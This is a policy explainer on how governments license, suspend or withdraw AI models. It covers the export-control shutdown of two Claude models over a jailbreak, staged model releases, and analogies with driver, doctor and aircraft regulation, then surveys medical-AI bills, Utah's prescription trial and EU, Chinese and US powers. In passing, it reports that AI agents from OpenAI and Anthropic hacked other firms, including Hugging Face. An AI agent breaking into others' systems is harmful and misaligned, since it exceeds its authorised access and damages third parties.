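Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new safety classifier to recognize and block the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest Fable 5 may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the software notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

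The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than the old safeguards did, especially during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, as a margin of safety, and some users had complained. It widened that margin to satisfy the government, although by the company's own account the technique it was trying to stop exposed only routine defensive work.

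The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately describes their view of the old safeguards, it is somewhat at odds with the order, since Kessler told Congress that the department relies on CAISI to assess such risks. But strong safeguards can still have a gap, and CAISI's findings are not public.

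The change was to the deployed system around Fable 5's weights, and neither Anthropic nor the government reported any retraining of the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* still described the result as a new version of Fable 5. If a permit had covered only the weights, a regulator would have had nothing new to approve on June 30.

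Besides the new classifier, reinstatement required commitments from Anthropic that extended to future models, although the dispute was about one flaw in one product. In his last letter, which the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, along with computing power for government testing.

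### A suspension without a permit

In practice, Lutnick's letter worked much like the suspension of a version permit. He named two models, and customers could keep using all of Anthropic's others. The company shut both down in under five hours. It then had a strong reason to restore them quickly, and a fixed Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks. Cruise, by contrast, never regained its driverless permits in California.

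Lutnick's order took an odd legal form, though, because it did not forbid Americans to use either model. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital could not. Transformer argued that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. Sacks's account supports this, because the request he describes was to fix or withdraw the model and did not mention foreigners. Export law gave the department a quick way to force a withdrawal, but the law's tests concern foreign users and foreign armies, and give little guidance on when a jailbreak makes a model too dangerous to sell.

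No other published standard applied. The four House members asked Lutnick what evidence he had required, whether other models on the market had the same abilities, and what would lead him to lift the order. Anthropic warned that treating every narrow jailbreak this way would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since no developer can yet prevent them all. The company has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreak severity. An administration official told Axios that other models did not matter because they fell below the level of Mythos. That would explain why the government left GPT-5.5 alone even if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. But this standard is based on a model's capabilities, and officials had not objected to Fable 5's capabilities before its release.

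It was also hard to know what would end the suspension. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. In an earlier Axios report quoted by Transformer, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Lutnick's letter based the controls on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models. The news outlet Semafor reported another motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. A new classifier would address the jailbreak but do little about the other concerns. Lutnick explained how to apply for a license, but he restored access both times by letter, after talks with the company. Even after the first time he restored access,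 Wingrove and Metz could not establish what steps had satisfied the government.

California's suspension of Cruise had no end date either, but the DMV published its findings and the rules behind them on the day it acted, and it sent Cruise a list of questions to answer. Lutnick's letter was private until reporters obtained copies a few days later. Secrecy can be justified when the evidence would help attackers, and the government may have believed that every extra hour was dangerous, but neither explains why it could not say in general terms what Anthropic had to do. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

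### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Within two weeks, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved customers at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind before a launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

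OpenAI agreed to the request. On June 26 it opened a preview of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to about 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names to the government and got feedback on them. The company had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

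OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that Sol, the most capable of the three, had found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own. It also said that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI ran more tests, with OpenAI's technical staff on hand in Washington, and the public launch followed on July 9. Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

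Unlike with Fable 5, nobody had reported a failure in GPT-5.6's safeguards, so the government acted because of the model's ability alone. GPT-5.6 was also new, so nobody lost a service they already relied on. Its public launch was delayed by 13 days, counting from the preview, while Fable 5 was offline for 19 days.

The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), pointing out that an executive order President Trump had signed on June 2 rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. The order sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. But Kessler said at the July hearing that companies now understand his bureau can restrict their models if they don't use that arrangement, according to S&P Global. OpenAI was legally free to refuse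 the government's request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models in one evening.

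## How are drivers, doctors and aircraft licensed and suspended?

US states license drivers and doctors as individuals, and a license stays valid as its holder gains or loses skills. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, certifies each aircraft that matches it, and must approve any major change. A permit for an AI model version would borrow from both, because every copy of a version has the same faults, as aircraft of one type often do, while people give a chatbot work as varied as a doctor's. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing medical AI much as states license doctors, and Utah began testing AI prescription renewals in January 2026.

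### Drivers

A driver's license belongs to one person and covers any vehicle in a given class. California's DMV, which suspended Cruise's permits, also counts points against each driver. Speeding, running a red light or causing a crash usually adds one point. Drunk driving, reckless driving, leaving the scene of a crash or driving on a suspended license adds two. The DMV's response depends on how many points a driver collects within one, two or three years.

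| DMV's response | Points in 12 months | Points in 24 months | Points in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Notice that it intends to suspend | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| One year of probation, including a six-month suspension | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Suppose a driver gets a speeding ticket in January and causes a crash in June. She now has two points and receives a warning letter. In November she drives recklessly, and a court convicts her. That makes four points in less than a year, so the DMV suspends her license for six months. If she had gone to traffic school after the speeding ticket, the DMV would not have counted that point, and she would have received only the notice. She would also have received only the notice if she had driven recklessly the following February, because by then the January ticket would have been more than 12 months old.

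Point systems let the state suspend a driver for a pattern of small offenses, none of which would justify a suspension alone. A fixed count would work poorly for AI, because a chatbot that holds millions of conversations a day could reach four violations within minutes. A regulator would have to look at the rate of violations instead.

A single offense can be enough for a suspension. If a driver aged 21 or over has a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more, the DMV suspends the license for four months for a first offense, without waiting for a criminal conviction. Many first offenders can get a restricted license in the meantime. It may allow trips to work and to a treatment course, or let the driver go anywhere in a car fitted with a device that stops the engine from starting if it detects alcohol. To get a full license back after a conviction, the driver must finish a drunk-driving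 course, show proof of insurance and pay a fee.

The DMV can also order a new test when it has reason to think someone can no longer drive safely. California doctors must report patients who have disorders that cause lapses of consciousness, and police officers and relatives can ask for a retest. The DMV may test the driver's eyesight, knowledge of the rules and driving. Someone who does badly can lose the license without having broken any law. An AI regulator would need a similar power, because a model can turn out to be dangerous even if its developer followed every rule.

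### Doctors

A state medical license generally covers all of medicine and surgery. Other health workers have a narrower scope of practice, which is the set of tasks the law allows them to perform. A dermatologist who wanted to operate on hearts would not need a new license, but she would need a hospital's permission. If an operation went wrong, the medical board and the courts would compare her work with that of a competent heart surgeon. Much of the restriction on what a doctor does therefore comes from hospitals, insurers and the threat of a lawsuit.

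A medical board can seek an interim suspension when a doctor seems too dangerous to keep working during an investigation. In California, the board must ask an administrative law judge. Under section 11529 of the state's Government Code, the board must show that the doctor has violated the medical practice law, is about to violate it, or is too ill to practice safely, and that letting the doctor continue would endanger the public. The judge must also find that the board has a reasonable probability of winning the full case, and that the likely injury to the public without the suspension outweighs the likely injury to the doctor from it. Courts have generally allowed states to suspend a license before a full hearing when the danger is urgent.

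California's medical board oversees roughly 150,000 doctors and receives around 10,000 complaints a year, but typically obtains only a few dozen interim suspensions. This suggests that a standard this demanding produces few emergency suspensions, and it might do the same if copied for AI. The low number doesn't prove that the board is too timid, because many complaints are minor or unfounded.

Probation is a common outcome in serious cases. The board often revokes the license but holds off on enforcing the revocation for several years while the doctor meets certain conditions. She may have to take courses, undergo drug tests, stop prescribing some medicines or let a monitor review her patient records. If she breaks the conditions, the board can enforce the revocation. Since 2019, California doctors on probation for certain serious offenses, including sexual misconduct, have had to tell patients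 about their probation before treating them.

A doctor who has lost her license must usually wait several years before she can ask for it back. In California she needs recommendations from at least two doctors who know what she has been doing since the medical board disciplined her. The board can refuse, or return the license with a new period of probation.

A medical license can last for decades, even though medicine and the doctor both change. Someone who qualified in 1990 may now use drugs and machines that did not exist then. California requires its doctors to complete 50 hours of continuing education every two years, which is a light check. The arrangement is tolerable because the license belongs to a legal person who remains accountable. If a surgeon harms a patient at 60, the board can discipline the same person it licensed at 30, using her full record since then. The patient can also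 sue her, and she could lose her income and reputation.

A model version can't be held accountable for its mistakes in any of these ways. Wren 3 has no money to pay a patient and no career to protect. Its developer has both, but the developer can change the model's behavior in days by fine-tuning it, and may not foresee every effect. So the main reason for letting a license stay valid while its holder learns for years applies to AI companies and not to sets of weights.

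### Aircraft

The FAA issues a type certificate for an aircraft design and a separate airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. To get an airworthiness certificate, an aircraft must match the approved design and be safe to fly. The certificate remains effective only while the aircraft is maintained as the rules require. This lets the FAA ground one badly maintained plane without grounding others of the same design. When the design itself is unsafe, the agency usually issues an airworthiness directive, which requires every owner to inspect or repair the aircraft by a deadline.

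A manufacturer can also change a design after approval. FAA rules call a change minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Every other change is major. For a major change, the manufacturer applies to amend its type certificate, and another company that wants to modify the design applies for a supplemental one. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to examine nearly the whole design again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. The FAA did not require a new one for Boeing's 737 MAX, which it approved in March 2017 by amending a certificate from 1967.

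Grounding an entire aircraft type is rare. The FAA grounded the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, using different legal tools.

| | DC-10 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| What the FAA did | Suspended the type certificate | Ordered airlines not to fly the aircraft, and left the type certificate in force |
| Start | June 6, 1979 | March 13, 2019 |
| End | July 13, 1979 | November 18, 2020 |
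| Length | 37 days | 616 days |
| Main conditions for return | Inspections of the engine mountings and a ban on one maintenance method | New flight-control software, rewiring, new pilot training and a test flight of each stored aircraft |

On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing while taking off from Chicago. The crash killed 273 people, two of them on the ground. Inspectors then found damage to the pylons of other DC-10s. Investigators traced the damage on the crashed aircraft to a maintenance shortcut. Mechanics had used a forklift to remove the engine and pylon together, although McDonnell Douglas recommended taking the engine off first.

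The FAA had grounded airlines that had never used the shortcut. That was reasonable in early June, when nobody could be sure whether the design or the maintenance was to blame, but the regulator also needs a quick way to narrow or lift a suspension once the cause becomes clear. An AI regulator could easily be just as unsure whether a fault lay in the weights or in one hospital's setup.

The 737 MAX had a design fault. Its MCAS software could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Bad sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The new software compares two sensors, activates only once each time they show a problem, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull back. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing certify newly built MAX aircraft on the agency's behalf and inspected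 each one itself.

Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development so it could operate at low speeds. When it settled a criminal charge in 2021, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training airline pilots need. That group did not know about the change and left MCAS out of its report. The rules for approving changes were already strict, but like California's rules for Cruise, they depended on the company describing its software honestly.

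### Is a model more like an aircraft or a doctor?

Millions of people can use one model version at the same time, and they all get answers from the same weights. If Wren 3.1 recommends a dangerous dose to one user, it is likely to do so for anyone else who phrases the question the same way. An incompetent doctor harms only her own patients, and suspending her leaves other doctors free to work. A model version is much closer to an aircraft type, because one confirmed failure is evidence about every copy, which gives a regulator good reason to act on all of them at once.

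A shared fault can also be repaired for every customer within hours, once the developer corrects the weights or adds a filter. Nobody can correct a mistaken belief among 150,000 doctors that quickly. But a bad change spreads just as fast, and so does the disruption when a regulator shuts a version down.

The comparison with aircraft doesn't hold for testing. An airliner is built for one job, so the FAA can list most of what it must withstand, including engine failures, heavy loads and bad weather. Wren might draft a lease in one conversation and answer a question about chest pain in the next, so a developer can test it on many tasks but can't list everything people will ask.

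Because doctors' work is open-ended, medicine judges their individual decisions against what a competent practitioner would have done. This standard can cover situations that nobody anticipated when the doctor qualified. But applying it is slow, and it depends on someone noticing the mistake and someone else being held responsible for it.

A sensible permit would therefore treat the model version like an aircraft type when deciding what to switch off, and treat the company like a doctor when deciding who must answer for the harm. Proposals to license medical AI partly do this, but they focus mostly on the company.

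### Licensing AI to practice medicine

Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is the model for many of these bills. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the institute, which favors wider use of AI. Its bill would treat AI that diagnoses or treats patients as a health care provider instead of a medical device. The label matters because states regulate medical practice, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can approve some future changes to medical software in advance.

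The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, introduced in March 2026, follows the same approach. A company would hold the license, and would need insurance equivalent to a human specialist's and a bond of at least $50,000. Anyone who owned 10 percent or more of the company would have to submit fingerprints. The license would state how independently the AI could work. At the middle level, the AI could carry out a treatment plan under the supervision of a human who could step in. At the highest level, it could diagnose and prescribe alone, but it could not prescribe controlled substances.

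The first license would be provisional, for up to two years. To earn a full license, or to work alone from the start, the AI would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably careful human in the same specialty. A new state board could use the penalties that medical boards use, including probation, suspension and revocation. It could also suspend a license if data showed that the AI's safety results were getting worse. Like the DMV when it retests drivers, the board would not have to find that the company had broken a rule.

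The license would belong to the company, but the Iowa bill also sets rules for individual versions. For two years after deploying each version, the company would have to keep an unalterable copy of its weights, decision logic and instructions, so that investigators could work out why the AI treated a patient as it did. The AI would also have to stay within the specifications and training data that the company had submitted to the board. On a strict reading, a retrained model could fall outside the license until the company submitted new information. The bill does not set out a procedure for submitting it.

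The August 2026 version of the Cicero Institute bill has a large exemption for components that a company can't access, such as another developer's general-purpose language model. A medical company that built its service on Wren could keep copies of its own instructions but have no record of the model weights that produced its advice. If Wren's developer then updated the model, investigators might be unable to reproduce an answer that harmed a patient.

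Several other provisions in the Iowa bill would make the license easy to get and hard to narrow. If the board did not decide on a complete application in time, normally within 90 days, the company could swear that it met the minimum requirements and receive a provisional license for up to 90 more days. The permit requirement described earlier would instead keep Wren off the market until the regulator acted.

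The board would need a two-thirds vote, or eight of its 11 members, to adopt new rules that materially restricted what licensed AI could do. The four members holding the seats for people with expertise in fields such as AI and health technology could therefore block a rule together. The board could still restrict an individual license, for instance by limiting it to certain illnesses. But the company could treat patients outside those limits if they consented and a doctor confirmed that they belonged to one of six groups, including people with several chronic conditions. To keep the AI away from complicated patients, the board might have to bring a disciplinary case.

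Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for independent doctors, told legislators that a trained human should serve as a safety check on such new systems. Iowa Public Radio (2026) reported that a Cicero lobbyist was the only speaker who supported the bill. Adam Meier, Cicero's health policy director, has attributed the opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have an income to protect, but Tibben's point about oversight doesn't depend on his motives. BillTrack50 lists the Iowa bill (*IA HSB766*, 2026) and a similar Idaho bill (*ID H0945*, 2026) as in committee.

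### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah let an AI system do part of a doctor's job without creating a new license. In October 2025, the state signed an agreement with the health company Doctronic (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). For 12 months, the state's licensing division would take no action over unlicensed practice if Doctronic's AI renewed prescriptions on the agreed terms. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, described this as giving "something that is not human a medical license" (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

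A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The original list had about 190 medicines, including blood thinners and antidepressants.

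The agreement reduces human review in three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Hospitals similarly give a new doctor more freedom as she gains experience.

But the agreement covers Doctronic's "artificial intelligence technology" and names no model version. Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, describes using patients' outcomes to train the AI further. The agreement doesn't require the three phases to restart after retraining. If the company changed its model after the 250th patient, the next 1,000 patients could get renewals from a version whose decisions no doctor had checked in advance. Later review might catch a problem, but only after the prescription had gone out.

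Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial after it had begun. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program immediately. Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a new medical judgment, because the patient may have developed side effects or started taking a drug that interacts with the one being renewed. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

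The state refused the next day. Its reason, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the program already met the normal standard of care. The department reminded the board that its role was advisory and said the AI office kept "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". In May, the consumer group Public Citizen backed the board's request in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). In June, the American College of Physicians urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

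The state had a good argument for the first phase, because the AI can't send out a bad renewal alone if a doctor really examines each one. That argument will no longer apply once the second phase begins, and the board objected mainly to what would happen then. The office that set up the trial also decides whether to stop it, which is awkward. California's medical board must persuade a judge before it can suspend a doctor, whereas Utah's AI office can end this agreement at any time and for any reason. But nobody outside the office can require it to consider the evidence.

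Early results were reassuring but limited. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had reviewed the cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed and rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, and the office had no strong evidence yet that patients benefited. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That comparison is more informative than the lack of incidents, since doctors were there to catch mistakes before anyone took the medicine. However, the data came from Doctronic, and the state was still arranging an independent check.

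In response to the board's complaints, Utah removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and invited the board to review data and future proposals. In July doctors were still checking every renewal, though Doctronic expected to move to automatic renewals soon. A second company, Legion Health, received permission to renew some psychiatric medicines.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who also advises Utah on medical AI, considers most of the medicines in Doctronic's trial low risk. She warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that a small permitted use can quickly grow into a much larger one. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that Utah approved three more trials in October 2026 that could eventually provide care without human review. TechSpot's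 *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) described a one-year trial in which AI will examine patients with mild or moderate acne and prescribe medicine for them.

Utah is also considering whether AI should eventually have something like a doctor's license. Under one option, which its slides call "physician licensure", the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce the rules. Other options include requiring AI to work with a doctor and overseeing each model throughout its life. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the national federation of state medical boards has issued guidance on AI as a tool for doctors but none on AI that works alone.

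A digital residency would have the same problem as Doctronic's three phases. The doctor who completes a residency is the same person who then treats patients, but a company could retrain its AI after the residency. The state would then have to decide whether the new version could start work or had to repeat the residency.

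## Which laws and bills let a government withdraw a model?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had an enforceable power to seek the withdrawal of a general-purpose AI model, but has not announced any use of that power. China goes further by requiring companies to register public AI services before launch. In the United States, no federal statute expressly lets an official suspend a model because it is dangerous, but several proposals would create that power.

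Most of these laws and bills let a government stop a model that needed no permission to launch. Of the laws now in force, only China's comes close to a true permit requirement for general-purpose chatbots.

| Power in force | Who holds it | What it can stop | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | A model on the EU market | None announced |
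| EU AI Act, certificates | Approved testing bodies | A high-risk AI system | None, because the requirements start in December 2027 |
| China's generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration of China | An AI service open to the public | Yes, including against unregistered services |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | Conduct that breaks the act | No fines for at least the first year |
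| EU data protection law | National privacy authorities | Use of people's personal data | Italy, against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025 |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Foreigners' access to a model | June 2026, against two Claude models |

### The EU's power over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. *Article 93* of the consolidated text lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can hold talks with the company first. If the company offers to reduce a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

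Under *Article 101*, a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Wren's developer had a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. A rich enough company could pay that and keep selling the model, at least until the Commission opened another case.

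In July 2026, the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lets it order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds at first sight that the company has broken the act. A developer might challenge this rule in court, because the Commission adopted it under provisions that let it set procedures for evaluating models and imposing fines, while Article 93 mentions only requests. Judges would have to decide whether procedural rules can create a power to give orders.

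The Commission can also gather its own evidence. *Article 92* lets its AI Office, which enforces these rules, evaluate a model when the company's information is not enough. Under the July regulation, the Commission can demand the weights and the same access the company's employees have. It can also make the company turn off logs that would show what the evaluators were testing. California's DMV had no comparable way to check Cruise's account.

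So far the Commission has used only its milder powers. It calls technical talks with companies "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies.

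A harder case followed in October, when the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. Withdrawal would also be an incomplete remedy if an agent did the damage during a company's own testing, because the company could still run the model internally.

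Since July 27 the AI Office has also had power over some deployed systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act to put the office in charge of products made by the same company as the model they run on, with some exceptions, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can prohibit, withdraw or recall these systems. It could therefore act against Wren's own app as well as the model underneath, but a national authority would still oversee a hospital service that another company had built on Wren.

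For these systems, the office can also impose a penalty for each day a company ignores an order, up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. For Wren's developer, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day. A daily penalty gives a company more reason to comply quickly than a single fine does, although this one would take about seven months to reach €300 million.

### Certificates for high-risk systems

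The AI Act has something closer to a permit for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. A company must check that such a system meets the act's requirements before selling it. In some cases an outside testing organization, called a notified body, checks the system and issues a certificate.

Under *Article 44*, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for the act's list of sensitive uses. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body (the organization that tests it) must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the company fixes the problem by a deadline. This is much like suspending a permit, except that the notified body, which may be a private business, makes the decision. The company being tested also pays the fees, so it may prefer a lenient tester.

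The certificate covers a system built for a particular purpose, so it would not by itself authorize Wren 3 as a general-purpose model. Many high-risk systems won't need a certificate. Among the sensitive uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an assessment by a notified body. A company that sells an AI tool for ranking job applicants can do its own assessment, so there would be no certificate to suspend. National authorities could still order the tool off the market.

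The EU's requirements for sensitive uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the original dates as August 2, 2026, and August 2, 2027. The EU delayed them because technical standards and the national systems for assessing products were not ready. A permit system for model versions would face the same difficulty, because a regulator can't fairly suspend a model's permit for failing a standard that hasn't been written yet.

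### China, South Korea and Italy

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements apply to general-purpose chatbots. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

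In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee tells companies to sample at least 1,000 test questions and have people check the answers. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a second set of questions that it should not answer. Many of the risks on the committee's list are political, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", so passing the tests shows little about whether a model could help someone attack a hospital network.

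China's regulator can order a provider to suspend a service that breaks the rules. Separate 2022 rules on algorithms let it cancel a registration that a company obtained with false information. In June 2025 it announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other AI products. Unregistered services were one of the targets. China's system shows that a government can require approval for hundreds of chatbots, but the system's main purpose is to control what they say.

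South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, lets the Ministry of Science and ICT investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. The order applies only to the violation, so a company that had failed to label AI-generated images could add the labels and keep its model running. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would hardly affect a large developer, though the developer might still obey to avoid a public dispute with the government.

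Italy used data protection law, rather than an AI law, to stop ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority cited a recent data leak and the lack of both age checks and a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI cut off access in Italy. Two weeks later, the authority published a list of conditions, including clearer privacy notices, a way to object to the use of one's data, and an age check. OpenAI restored the service on April 28 by changing its notices and account settings, without having to release a new model.

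The authority issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone in Italy who had downloaded them could keep using the model, and other companies could offer it from their own servers.

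These orders worked quickly because a chatbot can hardly run without processing what its users type. But a privacy authority could not use this power against a model that handled personal data lawfully, even if the model explained how to make a nerve agent. Italy might also be unable to act alone against OpenAI again. OpenAI has since made an Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's authority would now normally take the lead.

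### US law in force

The federal government's main measures on AI safety are voluntary. The executive order of June 2, 2026, rules out mandatory licensing. In August the White House followed the order with a voluntary framework but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check what happens when government testers find a dangerous flaw. On September 29 companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The accord does not create a legal power to suspend a model, even if the auditors find problems.

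Officials have instead used powers that Congress created for other purposes. The clearest example is the export-control letter that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The Defense Department also labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which can shut a company out of military work. A federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the department had acted unlawfully, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). That ruling doesn't settle whether the export-control letter was legal, but it shows that judges will examine such uses of existing powers when a case reaches them.

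In 2021 the photo-app company Everalbum settled with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and agreed to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Deletion is more drastic than suspension because it removes the model's weights. But the commission was punishing the misuse of data and did not have to decide whether the models were safe.

Three states have legislated on the most capable models, and none of their laws lets an official suspend one.

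- **California:** SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.
- **New York:** The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar duties. The legislature's first version banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.
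- **Illinois:** The legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies independent outside audits as its main difference from the other two.

The ban that New York dropped would have let the attorney general ask a judge to stop a model because it was too dangerous. Under current laws, a developer can publish an accurate report about a dangerous model and still release it legally.

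### Lawsuits that could stop a model

A judge can order a company to stop doing something even if no regulator has that power, and two lawsuits filed in November 2026 test how far that power might extend to AI companies. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Four days later, California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state blames inadequate safeguards for a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

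The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, which allow a judge to ban a practice. Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard when the danger is mostly in the future. The attorney general doesn't have to show such a loss. The nonprofits also want to stop a whole line of research at five companies, far more than suspending one version. A judge would probably find it easier to order one company to fix one product after a documented attack.

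Both cases were less than a month old in early December. Even a strong case could take years, though a judge can issue a temporary order sooner. Lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute for a suspension power in an emergency, but people can bring them if they think the regulator has failed to act.

### Proposals in Congress

Two U.S. House bills from July 2026 would give federal officials an express power to stop a model. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September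 2025.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The commerce secretary | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Introduced July 2026 |
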